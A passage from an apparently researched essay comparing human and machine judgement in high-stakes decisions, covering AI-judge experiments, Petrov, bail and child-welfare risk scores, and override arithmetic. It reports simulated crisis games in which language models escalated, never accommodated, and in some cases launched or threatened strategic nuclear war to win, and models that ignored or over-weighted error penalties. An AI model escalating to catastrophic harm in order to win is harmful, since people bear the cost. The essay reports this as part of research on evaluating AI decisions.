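With training, the models learned to do this, but they then made worse decisions when the information was complete. The researchers addressed this by using two models in sequence, one to check that both costs were present and another to decide. This gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six models tested. The result is encouraging for anyone designing a benefits system, because a program that pauses to check what would happen to the family if it were wrong does part of what people hope an official will do. But the researchers had told the models that a cost might be missing and which two costs to look for, and nothing in a benefits file would show that it omits a harm nobody had imagined.

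### Caring about it

A system that read the letter, raised C1 and continued the payments would have given the mistake more weight than usual. Many people would still feel that it hadn't taken the family's situation seriously, because nothing that happened to the family mattered to it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known early version of this objection. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple chatbot whose most famous script played a therapist. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*, distinguishes deciding, which a programmer can automate, from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, choosing comes from judgement and can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

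Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes get them right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he explains that he sees no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but that its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns because it must learn about the world differently from a person. He thought people could fail in the same way, and borrowed the political theorist Hannah Arendt's complaint that government policymakers "did not judge; they calculated".

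The philosopher John Haugeland put the objection more bluntly in a paper on language, remarking that computers don't give a damn. He also proposed a test based on a story about a friend whose pet rat followed her around campus. *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on the paper, retells it. One day a dog frightened the rat and it ran up the leg of her jeans, so "very sheepishly" she had to take them down in front of delighted passers-by. The test is to translate "sheepishly" into German, which has several words for "sheepish", some of them meaning simple or stupid. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating the friend's embarrassment, and that this requires having a self that embarrassment can threaten.

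Today's language models easily translate stories like this and can explain why they are funny. It is much more likely that translating the story never required a self that can be embarrassed than that the models have one. This weakens Haugeland's argument about language more than his remark about caring. If a model can handle embarrassment correctly in a text without feeling any, its sensitive summary of a mother's letter isn't evidence that it cares what happens to her.

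The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who took the phrase about not giving a damn from Haugeland, drew the distinction again in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called the kind of calculation computers excel at "reckoning". He defined "judgment" as dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, and appropriate to the situation. This notion is much wider than the economists'. Smith requires a judge to be committed to getting the world right, while Agrawal and colleagues require only that she put a figure on each outcome.

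The word "dispassionate" matters here because it separates caring from being upset. Weizenbaum made a similar point about surgeons, who need some psychological distance to cut into a patient but should still be aware, at some level, that the patient is a whole person. An official who processes a stoppage calmly may care more about the family than one who cries over it. Solove and Matsumi give emotion a larger role. They follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks emotions involve an awareness of what is important, and they point out that algorithms have no emotions.

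For Smith, caring is also part of understanding, because a system grasps that something is true only if the difference between right and wrong matters to it. Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, thinks this still holds for language models, which can talk about their beliefs and desires but in her view have no self for which anything is at stake. She classes their medal-winning performances in mathematics competitions as reckoning. This position is hard to test, since no achievement would count as judgement unless the system also cared. Haugeland's claim is easier to test because he named something that computers would be unable to do.

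### If it behaves as though it cares

The usual reply is that caring matters only for what it leads people to do. If a program reliably keeps the payments going when an honest family might lose its home, and an official who cares deeply forgets to ask about the rent, the family is better off with the program. The computer scientist John McCarthy made this argument against Weizenbaum in 1976. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that a lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and that machine therapy would lead patients to regard themselves as objects.

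Damage to a patient's self-image is also a bad result, so someone who defends judging systems by their behaviour could include it in the test. A stronger objection is that some people want more than good results. Susienka, for example, requires that somebody bear the moral weight of a decision, and no record of good behaviour could satisfy that requirement. But people who ask whether a system takes stakes seriously enough to be safe need to know how it behaves, and researchers can measure that.

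The measurements so far are mixed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave language models exam questions and let them decline to answer. A correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing, and a wrong answer carried a penalty that varied from a tenth of a point to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99 per cent sure, by the same arithmetic as in the benefit example. The models answered nearly everything, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide made almost no difference.

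The researchers then stopped letting the models decide whether to answer, and applied the threshold themselves to the confidence each model had reported. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, every model they list did better, but all of them still scored worse than if they had declined every question, because they were far too confident in their answers. An office that copied this arrangement could see and change its threshold, but it would still need to check the confidence scores.

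Wang and colleagues tested 2025 models with only exam points at stake, so their results are a poor guide to how today's best models would treat an eviction. Other experiments found more sensitivity to stakes. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing a card game generally took fewer risks as the cost of entering each hand rose, though some adjusted much more than others. Yamin and colleagues, summarising earlier evaluations, describe the leading models as imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers. Small models of the kind an agency might run on its own computers to keep claimants' data private did much worse before training, and often made choices that were inconsistent with the probability they had just stated.

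A model can be cautious without weighing anything. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47 per cent of questions when the threshold was only 10 per cent. It also cites Kim and Jung, who found that instructing a model to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. The equivalent in a benefits office would be a model that recommended leniency because the prompt mentioned it, and did so equally for a family facing eviction and a family with savings.

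Some evidence suggests that models represent stakes internally. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguished high-stakes from low-stakes questions. When the researchers strengthened it, the model advised someone buying a laptop to consider their long-term financial goals. When they weakened it, the model became less hesitant about serious decisions. In its effect on behaviour, the pattern is something like a sense of how serious a decision is. But an engineer can weaken it by the same amount in every copy of a model overnight. Overwork can dull officials' concern too, but nobody can dull it in all of them so uniformly or quickly.

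Smith could accept all these findings and still say that caring has practical effects that tests like these miss. An official who is worried about a family may, without being told to, ring the landlord, ask a colleague whether the housing department has an emergency fund, or refuse to sign when her manager wants the backlog cleared by Friday. Whether a program could be built to do these things as reliably is an open question about behaviour. Experiments are needed to answer it, and to find out how judges and models compare in serious cases.

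### Conveying that one cares

Conveying concern is harder to automate than it seems. It looks like the easiest of the four abilities because a language model can write a warmer letter than most benefits offices do. According to Berry, Weizenbaum worried in the 1970s about programs that feigned sympathy while following their instructions, because they turned what might have been a real exchange between two people into an alienating one. Solove and Matsumi accept that algorithms may be able to mimic what a person would say, but deny that there is any understanding or feeling behind it.

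Software can convey concern if that means only producing the right words. But if conveying concern means telling the family something true about how the office regards them, the words matter only as far as the facts support them. By that standard, a human letter also fails if the official who signed it never opened the file.

An office that uses software can still be honest with the family. It could write that the eviction notice raised the level of proof it required from 90 to 98 per cent, that the evidence of fraud fell short of that, and that the payments will therefore continue while it makes enquiries. This would be true whoever drafted it, and it would show the family that their situation had made a difference. An official who had read the mother's letter could also truthfully say that she was worried about the children, but the office could not truthfully say that about the program.

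## Whether people weigh serious outcomes better than machines do

Many defenders of human decisions believe that an experienced person responds to what is at stake, while a machine merely applies its rule. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested part of this belief by giving language models two cases that American federal judges had already decided in an experiment, then comparing the results.

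### A war crimes appeal and a car crash

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 31 judges decided the appeal of a senior officer convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. Some read about an officer who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while others read about one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

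The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two officers. A judge who stuck to the law would have followed the precedent and ignored the officer's character, because his behaviour after a war has little bearing on whether he aided crimes during it. The judges' written reasons never mentioned his character.

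In *Judge AI* (2026, first circulated in January 2025), Posner and Saran had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide the same appeal 100 times. It upheld the conviction about 22 percentage points less often when the precedent favoured reversal, and the convicted officer's character made no significant difference. GPT-4o differed most from human judges when the precedent supported conviction and the officer was remorseful. In those cases it upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so only about 40 per cent of the time.

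Prompting didn't make GPT-4o decide like the judges. When the researchers told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, its response mentioned the officer's remorse but treated it as irrelevant. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules, it gave realist-sounding reasons for the same result.

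The second, more ordinary case was a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. An earlier court had valued the injured passenger's pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law at the time capped it at $250,000.

Some judges had to follow Wyoming's fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to follow South Dakota's looser standard and apply the law of the state most closely connected to the case, usually the one where both parties live. The experimenters also varied where the accident happened and whether the passenger or the driver was the more sympathetic character.

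The judges gave the legally correct answer, as the experimenters defined it, 52 per cent of the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran the case 200 times on GPT-5, which gave the correct answer every time. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or the model.

The true gap is probably smaller than these figures. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The judges also had limited time and lacked the clerks and colleagues they would normally consult. And 200 runs of one model measure that model's consistency, so they are not equivalent to a sample of 200 decision-makers.

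OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on current models. The newest models in either paper, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, followed the law most strictly. Both scored 100 per cent on the car accident case, while older models scored between 50 and 92 per cent. GPT-4.1 had one of the lowest scores because of a consistent mistake. It applied South Dakota's standard correctly every time but never applied Wyoming's rule correctly, apparently because it defaulted to the law of the parties' home state whatever the rule required.

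In the war crimes appeal, Gemini 3 Pro also followed the precedent and ignored the officer's character, but a few other models were more lenient towards the remorseful officer. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed signs of his character because it received only summaries of the longest documents. This explanation is doubtful, since the statement of facts and the briefs described his character, and GPT-4o received those in full.

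### Bending the rule

Whether these results favour machines depends on why the judges departed from the law. The car accident offers the better evidence that they had a good reason. They applied the Kansas cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent. Sympathy can't explain this, because judges did not favour the more sympathetic party. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. The judges avoided the cap more often under South Dakota's standard, which gave them more discretion.

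If that explanation is right, the judges were responding to how serious the outcome was, as defenders of human decisions hope they will. Other judges have openly reached a similar conclusion. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. Courts in several other states have struck down similar caps.

But avoiding the cap also harms the driver, who would have had to pay about half of the $750,000 himself. Most of the judges' opinions did not mention how the cap would affect the passenger's compensation, so a driver who lost could not have challenged the reason that may have decided his case. If discretion is justified only where judges can state their reasons and others can check them, a hidden departure from the rule is not justified, even when it is humane.

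The judges' behaviour in the war crimes appeal is harder to defend. The two officers had done the same things, and the appeal concerned guilt, not punishment. Someone who took the victims' suffering seriously would have no reason to acquit the officer who later apologised. A judge might have treated his remorse as evidence that he never intended the crimes, but none of them wrote that.

Posner points out that the models resemble law students, and he doesn't conclude that they are better judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the war crimes appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* The students followed the precedent and ignored the officer's character. Posner asked in a lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare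 to Human Ones?*

This argument is weaker than it sounds. Students lack knowledge and experience, so most people wouldn't want them as judges, but that doesn't mean every difference between students and judges favours the judges. Similarly, a learner driver may check the mirrors more often than someone who has driven for thirty years.

Posner and Saran argue more persuasively that judges who bend rules can prevent absurd or unpopular results and so maintain public confidence in the law. That requires judges to bend the right rules in the right cases. The car accident is weak evidence that they do, and the war crimes appeal is evidence that they sometimes don't. The tendency isn't exclusively human either, since GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models also avoided the cap. Posner and Saran think these models may have picked up a widespread view from their training data that such caps are unfair.

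### The same case before different judges

A larger experiment suggests that arbitrary details can affect judges more than the law does. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) had 299 judges from seven countries decide an international criminal appeal and choose a prison sentence. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than the effects of irrelevant facts about the defendant and of an "anchor", a short, medium or long prison sentence that was assigned at random and so had no bearing on the gravity of the crime.

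Judges also differ from one another. The gap between American asylum judges shows this, although those judges saw different applicants. In a 1974 study, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge avoided that problem by giving 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States the same offenders' files. For one man convicted of extortion, the harshest sentence was 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient was three years and no fine. Both judges may have understood how serious the crime was and what prison would do to the man, but they disagreed greatly about what sentence that justified.

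A simple scoring program avoids this kind of variation, but a language model may not. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked several models which side should win a legal dispute. Some models changed their answer on up to half of the questions, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Those models are now old, and GPT-5's 200 identical performances suggest newer ones are steadier, at least when the law gives a clear answer.

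Consistency can also make errors harder to detect. When 50 judges make different mistakes, an offender's sentence depends partly on luck, but a lawyer can point to the disagreement as evidence that something is wrong. If every court used GPT-4.1, every Wyoming judgment in the car accident case would be wrong in the same way, so comparing the judgments would not expose the error.

### Large numbers of victims

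People are also poor at adjusting their concern to the number of people affected. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, participants considered how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it threatened 290,000 people, the median rose to 100,000. The grant was the same size in both cases, so participants who gave these answers would have funded an institute that saved 9,000 people from the smaller threat but rejected one that saved 90,000 from the larger. They seem to have responded to the proportion of people saved instead of the number. Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, calls this reduced sensitivity "psychophysical numbing".

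A better-known finding from the same field is less secure. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave more than twice as much to help a named seven-year-old girl in Mali as they did after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study with a larger sample and hypothetical donations, and found no difference. They concluded that people are insensitive to how many victims there are, but may not value one identified victim more.

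Judges may have the same difficulty. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes an experiment in which judges decided whether a jail could strip-search every new inmate. They were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the challenger was a female student arrested at a protest than when the challenger was a man arrested for a violent crime, even though they knew that their ruling would apply to everyone in the jail, which meant thousands of people.

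These failures matter more when a manager sets a threshold for a whole country, affecting a hundred thousand families, than when an official decides whether to stop one family's benefit. They also matter more when an official moves one applicant up a housing queue at the expense of somebody she will never meet. A formula has an advantage in such cases if it assigns a weight to each wrongful stoppage, because it then counts the ten-thousandth family as fully as the first.

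Language models don't automatically share this advantage. The models that Wang and colleagues tested kept answering exam questions when the penalty for a mistake rose a thousandfold, so they too failed to respond to scale.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the standard example of a person who grasped the stakes when a machine did not. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the country's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov's job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, and his superiors would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

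Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He had learned to expect that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He didn't fully trust the system, which the military had rushed into service. Ground radar showed nothing. He also told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut.

Most of these are reasons to think an attack was unlikely, and a programmer could have written them into the system. A rule requiring radar confirmation, for example, would have led to the same answer. The programmers had not foreseen the clouds, but Petrov could doubt the warning without foreseeing them, because it did not fit what he knew about how a war would start.

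The seriousness of the outcome probably mattered as well. Petrov later called his conclusion a 50-50 guess. At even odds, calling the alarm false makes sense only if wrongly reporting an attack is worse than failing to report a real one. A false report might have started a nuclear war. Failing to report a real attack by five missiles would have been terrible, but reporting it would not have stopped the missiles. If his recollection is accurate, Petrov's decision was roughly what the threshold formula recommends.

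Petrov's story shows that a person can weigh a serious outcome well under extreme pressure, but not how often people do. He is famous because he turned out to be right. Had the missiles been real, his reasoning would look like wishful thinking. He believed that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. Human judgement also failed twenty-five days earlier, when Soviet officers mistook a Korean airliner for a spy plane and ordered a pilot to shoot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

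It is also uncertain whether Petrov alone prevented a war. He could not launch anything himself, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a decision to retaliate would have needed confirmation from several systems. His superiors might have waited for the radar too.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can use simulated crises to study how language models might act in a position like Petrov's. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could contradict the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice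 with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell.

No model ever chose to withdraw or accommodate its opponent. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. The models showed little sign of the "nuclear taboo", the strong reluctance that has kept governments from using nuclear weapons since 1945. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, and Gemini was the only model to start an all-out war deliberately.

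The models' behaviour also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was fairly passive in open-ended games and lost them all, but it won three-quarters of those with a time limit. When it faced defeat at the deadline, it was prepared to use strategic nuclear weapons, the kind meant for an enemy's homeland. A player who took nuclear war seriously might reasonably take more risks when time was short, but would also accept some defeats to avoid such a war.

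Payne's games do not show that people would do better, because no people played. For comparison, he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which earlier models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That is some evidence in favour of people, though the experts were also playing a game. Payne's models also had a different task from Petrov, who had to judge whether a warning was true. They had to win a game in which nobody would really die. A model that escalates to win a game might behave differently if it believed the missiles were real, but nobody can test this safely.

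In the two court cases, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never departed from the law, but the court file stated what the law required. In the crisis games, Payne's models had a wide choice of actions and no rule that forbade the worst ones, so strict rule-following is reassuring only if someone has written a good rule for the situation.

### What people want as the stakes rise

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, a 2020 experiment by Filiz, Judek and colleagues published in PLOS ONE, tested the expectation that people care most about accuracy when a mistake would be grave. Each of 143 students at a German university played a businessperson who had to provide a service using either an algorithm, which would succeed 70 per cent of the time, or human experts, who would succeed 60 per cent. A draw from a pack of cards decided whether the service succeeded,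 and success earned the student four euros.

The students' tasks differed only in the service they had to provide. Some were assigned driving, reading medical scans or assessing criminal files, while others were assigned matchmaking, recipes or weather forecasts. They all knew that the algorithm was more likely to succeed, but 49.3 per cent of students with a serious task chose the humans, compared with 29.2 per cent of those with a trivial one. Filiz and colleagues call this "the tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people avoid the better method where its advantage matters most.

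The experiment was small, and its tasks differed in more than gravity. The students may not have believed that a driverless car in 2020 was safer than a driver, whatever they were told. They also rated the gravity of recipe selection at 7.9 out of 10, close to the 8.7 they gave criminal files, so they didn't see every task in the trivial group as trivial. Choosing the humans reduced a student's expected winnings by only 40 cents, so students could express a preference at little cost.

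Other research on the public's preferences is mixed. A survey by Grzymek and Puntschuh, which Filiz and colleagues cite, found that people were less willing to use algorithms for diagnosing disease or assessing credit than for checking spelling. But an experiment by Renier and colleagues, which varied how badly an algorithm's error would hurt someone, found that the severity had no effect. In a 2020 survey experiment with 958 people in the Netherlands, Theo Araujo and colleagues found that participants often rated specific AI decisions as highly as human experts' decisions, or higher, though many worried about automated decisions in general.

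In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that participants generally thought a human judge was fairer than an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could understand. So part of what people wanted from a human judge was a chance to speak and reasons they could follow, which a court can provide or withhold whether the judge is a human or an AI.

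A preference for human decisions is not evidence that humans decide better. Half of the German students with a grave task chose the humans even after learning that the humans would fail more often. Most people who answer surveys cannot compare judges' error rates with a program's. They may also be imagining an attentive judge and a crude program, when the actual choice is between a hurried official and a good program.

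The preference may still matter for legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance that an institution has the right to decide. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts. He found that their willingness to accept a decision depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure was fair, not only on whether they had won. A court that most people regard as unfair will have more trouble getting them to obey its rulings, however accurate they are. Posner gives a version of this argument for cases that could go either way, where he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

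Not every preference deserves this deference. If most people in a town preferred judges of their own race, the courts should not assign judges that way. Wanting to be heard, or wanting someone to be accountable for the result, is a much better reason for having a person decide than a vague dislike of computers.

It also matters whose preference it is and who bears the risk of a mistake. In a close case, a human decision may be no less accurate. At the success rates in the German experiment, choosing the human experts would mean ten more misread scans in every hundred. A patient who understands this and still wants a doctor to read her scan is accepting a risk to herself, whereas the students were playing the role of a business that made the choice for its customers.

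## Whether officials' overrides improve decisions

Most public bodies let software recommend a decision and give an official the power to override it. How well this works depends on how often the official reverses wrong recommendations, how often she reverses right ones, and how much each reversal matters.

### Errors mended and errors made

Overrides can add errors even when a reviewer is much more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer reverses 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and 10 per cent of the right ones, so she is six times as likely to reverse a wrong decision. She corrects 60 errors, but because the system made 900 right decisions, she also introduces 90 new ones, and the total rises from 100 to 130.

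Her overrides can still be worth having. They do more good than harm if a mended error matters more than 90/60, or 1.5, times as much as a new one. More generally, if a system gets a share e of its decisions wrong, and the reviewer reverses a share a of the wrong ones and a share b of the right ones, the break-even ratio is

b × (1 − e) / (a × e)

The reviewer's overrides can pass this test for one kind of decision and fail it for another. Suppose, as in the earlier benefits example, that wrongly continuing a payment causes one unit of harm and wrongly stopping one causes nine. If all 1,000 decisions are to stop payments, she restores them to 60 honest families and 90 fraudulent claimants, which prevents 540 units of harm and causes 90. If all 1,000 are to keep paying, she stops payments on 60 fraudulent claims and 90 honest ones, which prevents 60 units and causes 810. She is equally skilled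 in both cases, but her overrides reduce total harm only in the first. This supports laws like California's on health insurance, which requires a clinician for refusals of care but not for approvals.

The break-even ratio also depends on how accurate the system is. The table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the number of decisions the system gets wrong.

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Errors mended | Errors made | Errors after review | Break-even ratio |
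|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 190 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 106 | 8.2 |

At these rates, the reviewer reduces the number of errors only if the system is wrong more than about one time in seven. If the agency buys a better system, she has to override its decisions more selectively or she will do more harm than before. A real reviewer would probably adjust somewhat, but perhaps not enough.

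### Judges who overrule a risk score

Researchers can rarely fill in such a table for a real office, because they don't know which decisions were wrong. The problem is especially clear in American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released, or tell directly whether the judge was right.

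Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Cases went largely to whichever judge was on shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, which let the researchers see how defendants with each risk score behaved when free. From this they estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look unskilled merely for releasing more people.

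Judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. Their choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm's. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random, though this estimate is imprecise.

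Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everybody. If that estimate is right, the defendants kept in jail were on average a lower risk than those released.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, but differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other,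 low-risk defendants. Judges who had been police officers were less likely to beat the algorithm.

These differences seem to reflect skill more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. A court could in principle give its best judges more discretion, but most of the study's estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably.

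The judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings rarely lasted five minutes, and defendants attended by video link. The study is therefore good evidence about officials who review files, as many benefits staff do, but much weaker evidence about judges who have questioned the defendant and heard from the defendant's lawyer.

### What happened when a court tested the score

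In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners decide whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must first deposit cash. In a randomly chosen half of hearings from mid-2017 until the end of 2019, researchers gave the commissioner a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases. Commissioners departed from the recommendation 30 per cent of the time when they did not see it and about 25 per cent of the time when they did. Seeing it made no significant difference to how often they made the wrong decision. The researchers also estimated that applying the recommendation automatically would have required cash from more people who would have committed no crime if released without paying.

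Whether the commissioners did better than the score depends on how bad an unnecessary demand for cash is compared with a release that leads to a new crime. The evidence clearly favoured the commissioners only if the unnecessary demand is at least 1.78 times as bad. Many people would reject that weighting because it treats a needless bail payment as much worse than a crime. The evidence was inconclusive at lower ratios, and it did not favour the score alone at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

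Whether the commissioners or the score made better decisions depends partly on the harm in question. In the 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the commissioners were the better choice if an unnecessary demand for cash was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime the ratio was only 0.35, so the commissioners were the better choice even if a violent crime was nearly three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for cash. Only about 5 per cent of cases led to a violent crime, so most people the score would have required to pay cash posed no such danger. If a violent crime is considered 20 times as bad as an unnecessary demand for cash, the data give no clear answer. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), likewise found that the score's recommendations might be too severe unless a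 new crime was considered bad enough.

The full trial also found no effect on outcomes. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that the recommendations shifted commissioners' decisions modestly in the expected direction. For example, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, commissioners released 45 per cent on a signature with the score and 58 per cent without it. But 28 per cent of people in the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. The scores did not change violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities either.

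Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would behave differently depending on whether they had to pay bail. If so, the trial could hardly have detected the effects of good or bad overrides.

The two studies used different tools and made different comparisons, which may help explain why an algorithm outperformed most judges in one place but not the commissioners in another. Angelova and colleagues compared the judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, which tests which is better at choosing whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioners with the recommendations as issued, so their result also depends on how strict those recommendations were. A county can correct excessive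 strictness by changing the threshold, without relying on overrides, but changing the threshold won't correct a score that ranks people badly.

### Reports of child abuse

Researchers can best study overrides when they know that a score was wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a risk score and decide whether to send an investigator. A technical fault miscalculated some of the data behind the scores, so staff saw the wrong score for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one.

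The staff had other information, including the caller's allegation and the family's records. The Polish job centre figures showed only how often clerks agreed with the computer, but this study shows that the call screeners were not merely following the score on the screen. The study does not show that their decisions made children safer, because even a correctly calculated score can lead to the wrong decision.

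Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured children's safety directly in a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to review new reports. They have minutes to decide on each one and choose about 30 per cent for investigation. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

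In the trial, which had a sample of 4,681, children whose cases came to a team with access to the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams did not investigate a larger share of reports. The study used hospital records, which are more reliable here than an agency's own figures because an agency that investigates more families also finds more abuse.

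This shows that a score can help people decide, but the case for overrides depends on whether people also improve on the score. There is some evidence that they did. The teams with the tool investigated more of the children who later turned out to be in danger and fewer of those who were in better health, rather than simply investigating more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to things it did not measure, such as who was living in the home and what had changed since the last report. The gains were mostly in the more complex cases.

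The algorithm's score estimated how much danger a child was in. Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams also considered whether an investigation would reduce that danger. Suppose that two children have the same high score, but a social worker already visits one of them every week, and a violent man has just moved in with the other. An investigation would probably do more for the second child.

The county could not base decisions on the score alone, for legal and practical reasons, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if it had. They concluded that the teams with the tool probably did better than the score alone would have, and better than they would have under a rule requiring them to investigate every child above a certain score. These conclusions are less certain than the finding that injuries fell, because they rest on statistical modelling instead of a direct comparison.

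### Recruiters, students and doctors

Evidence from hiring is less encouraging. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs but let managers hire against the test's recommendation. Angelova and colleagues note that managers who frequently overrode the test ended up with worse staff, measured mainly by how long recruits stayed in the job. If these managers had overridden the test because they noticed something valuable that it missed, their staff should have been better.

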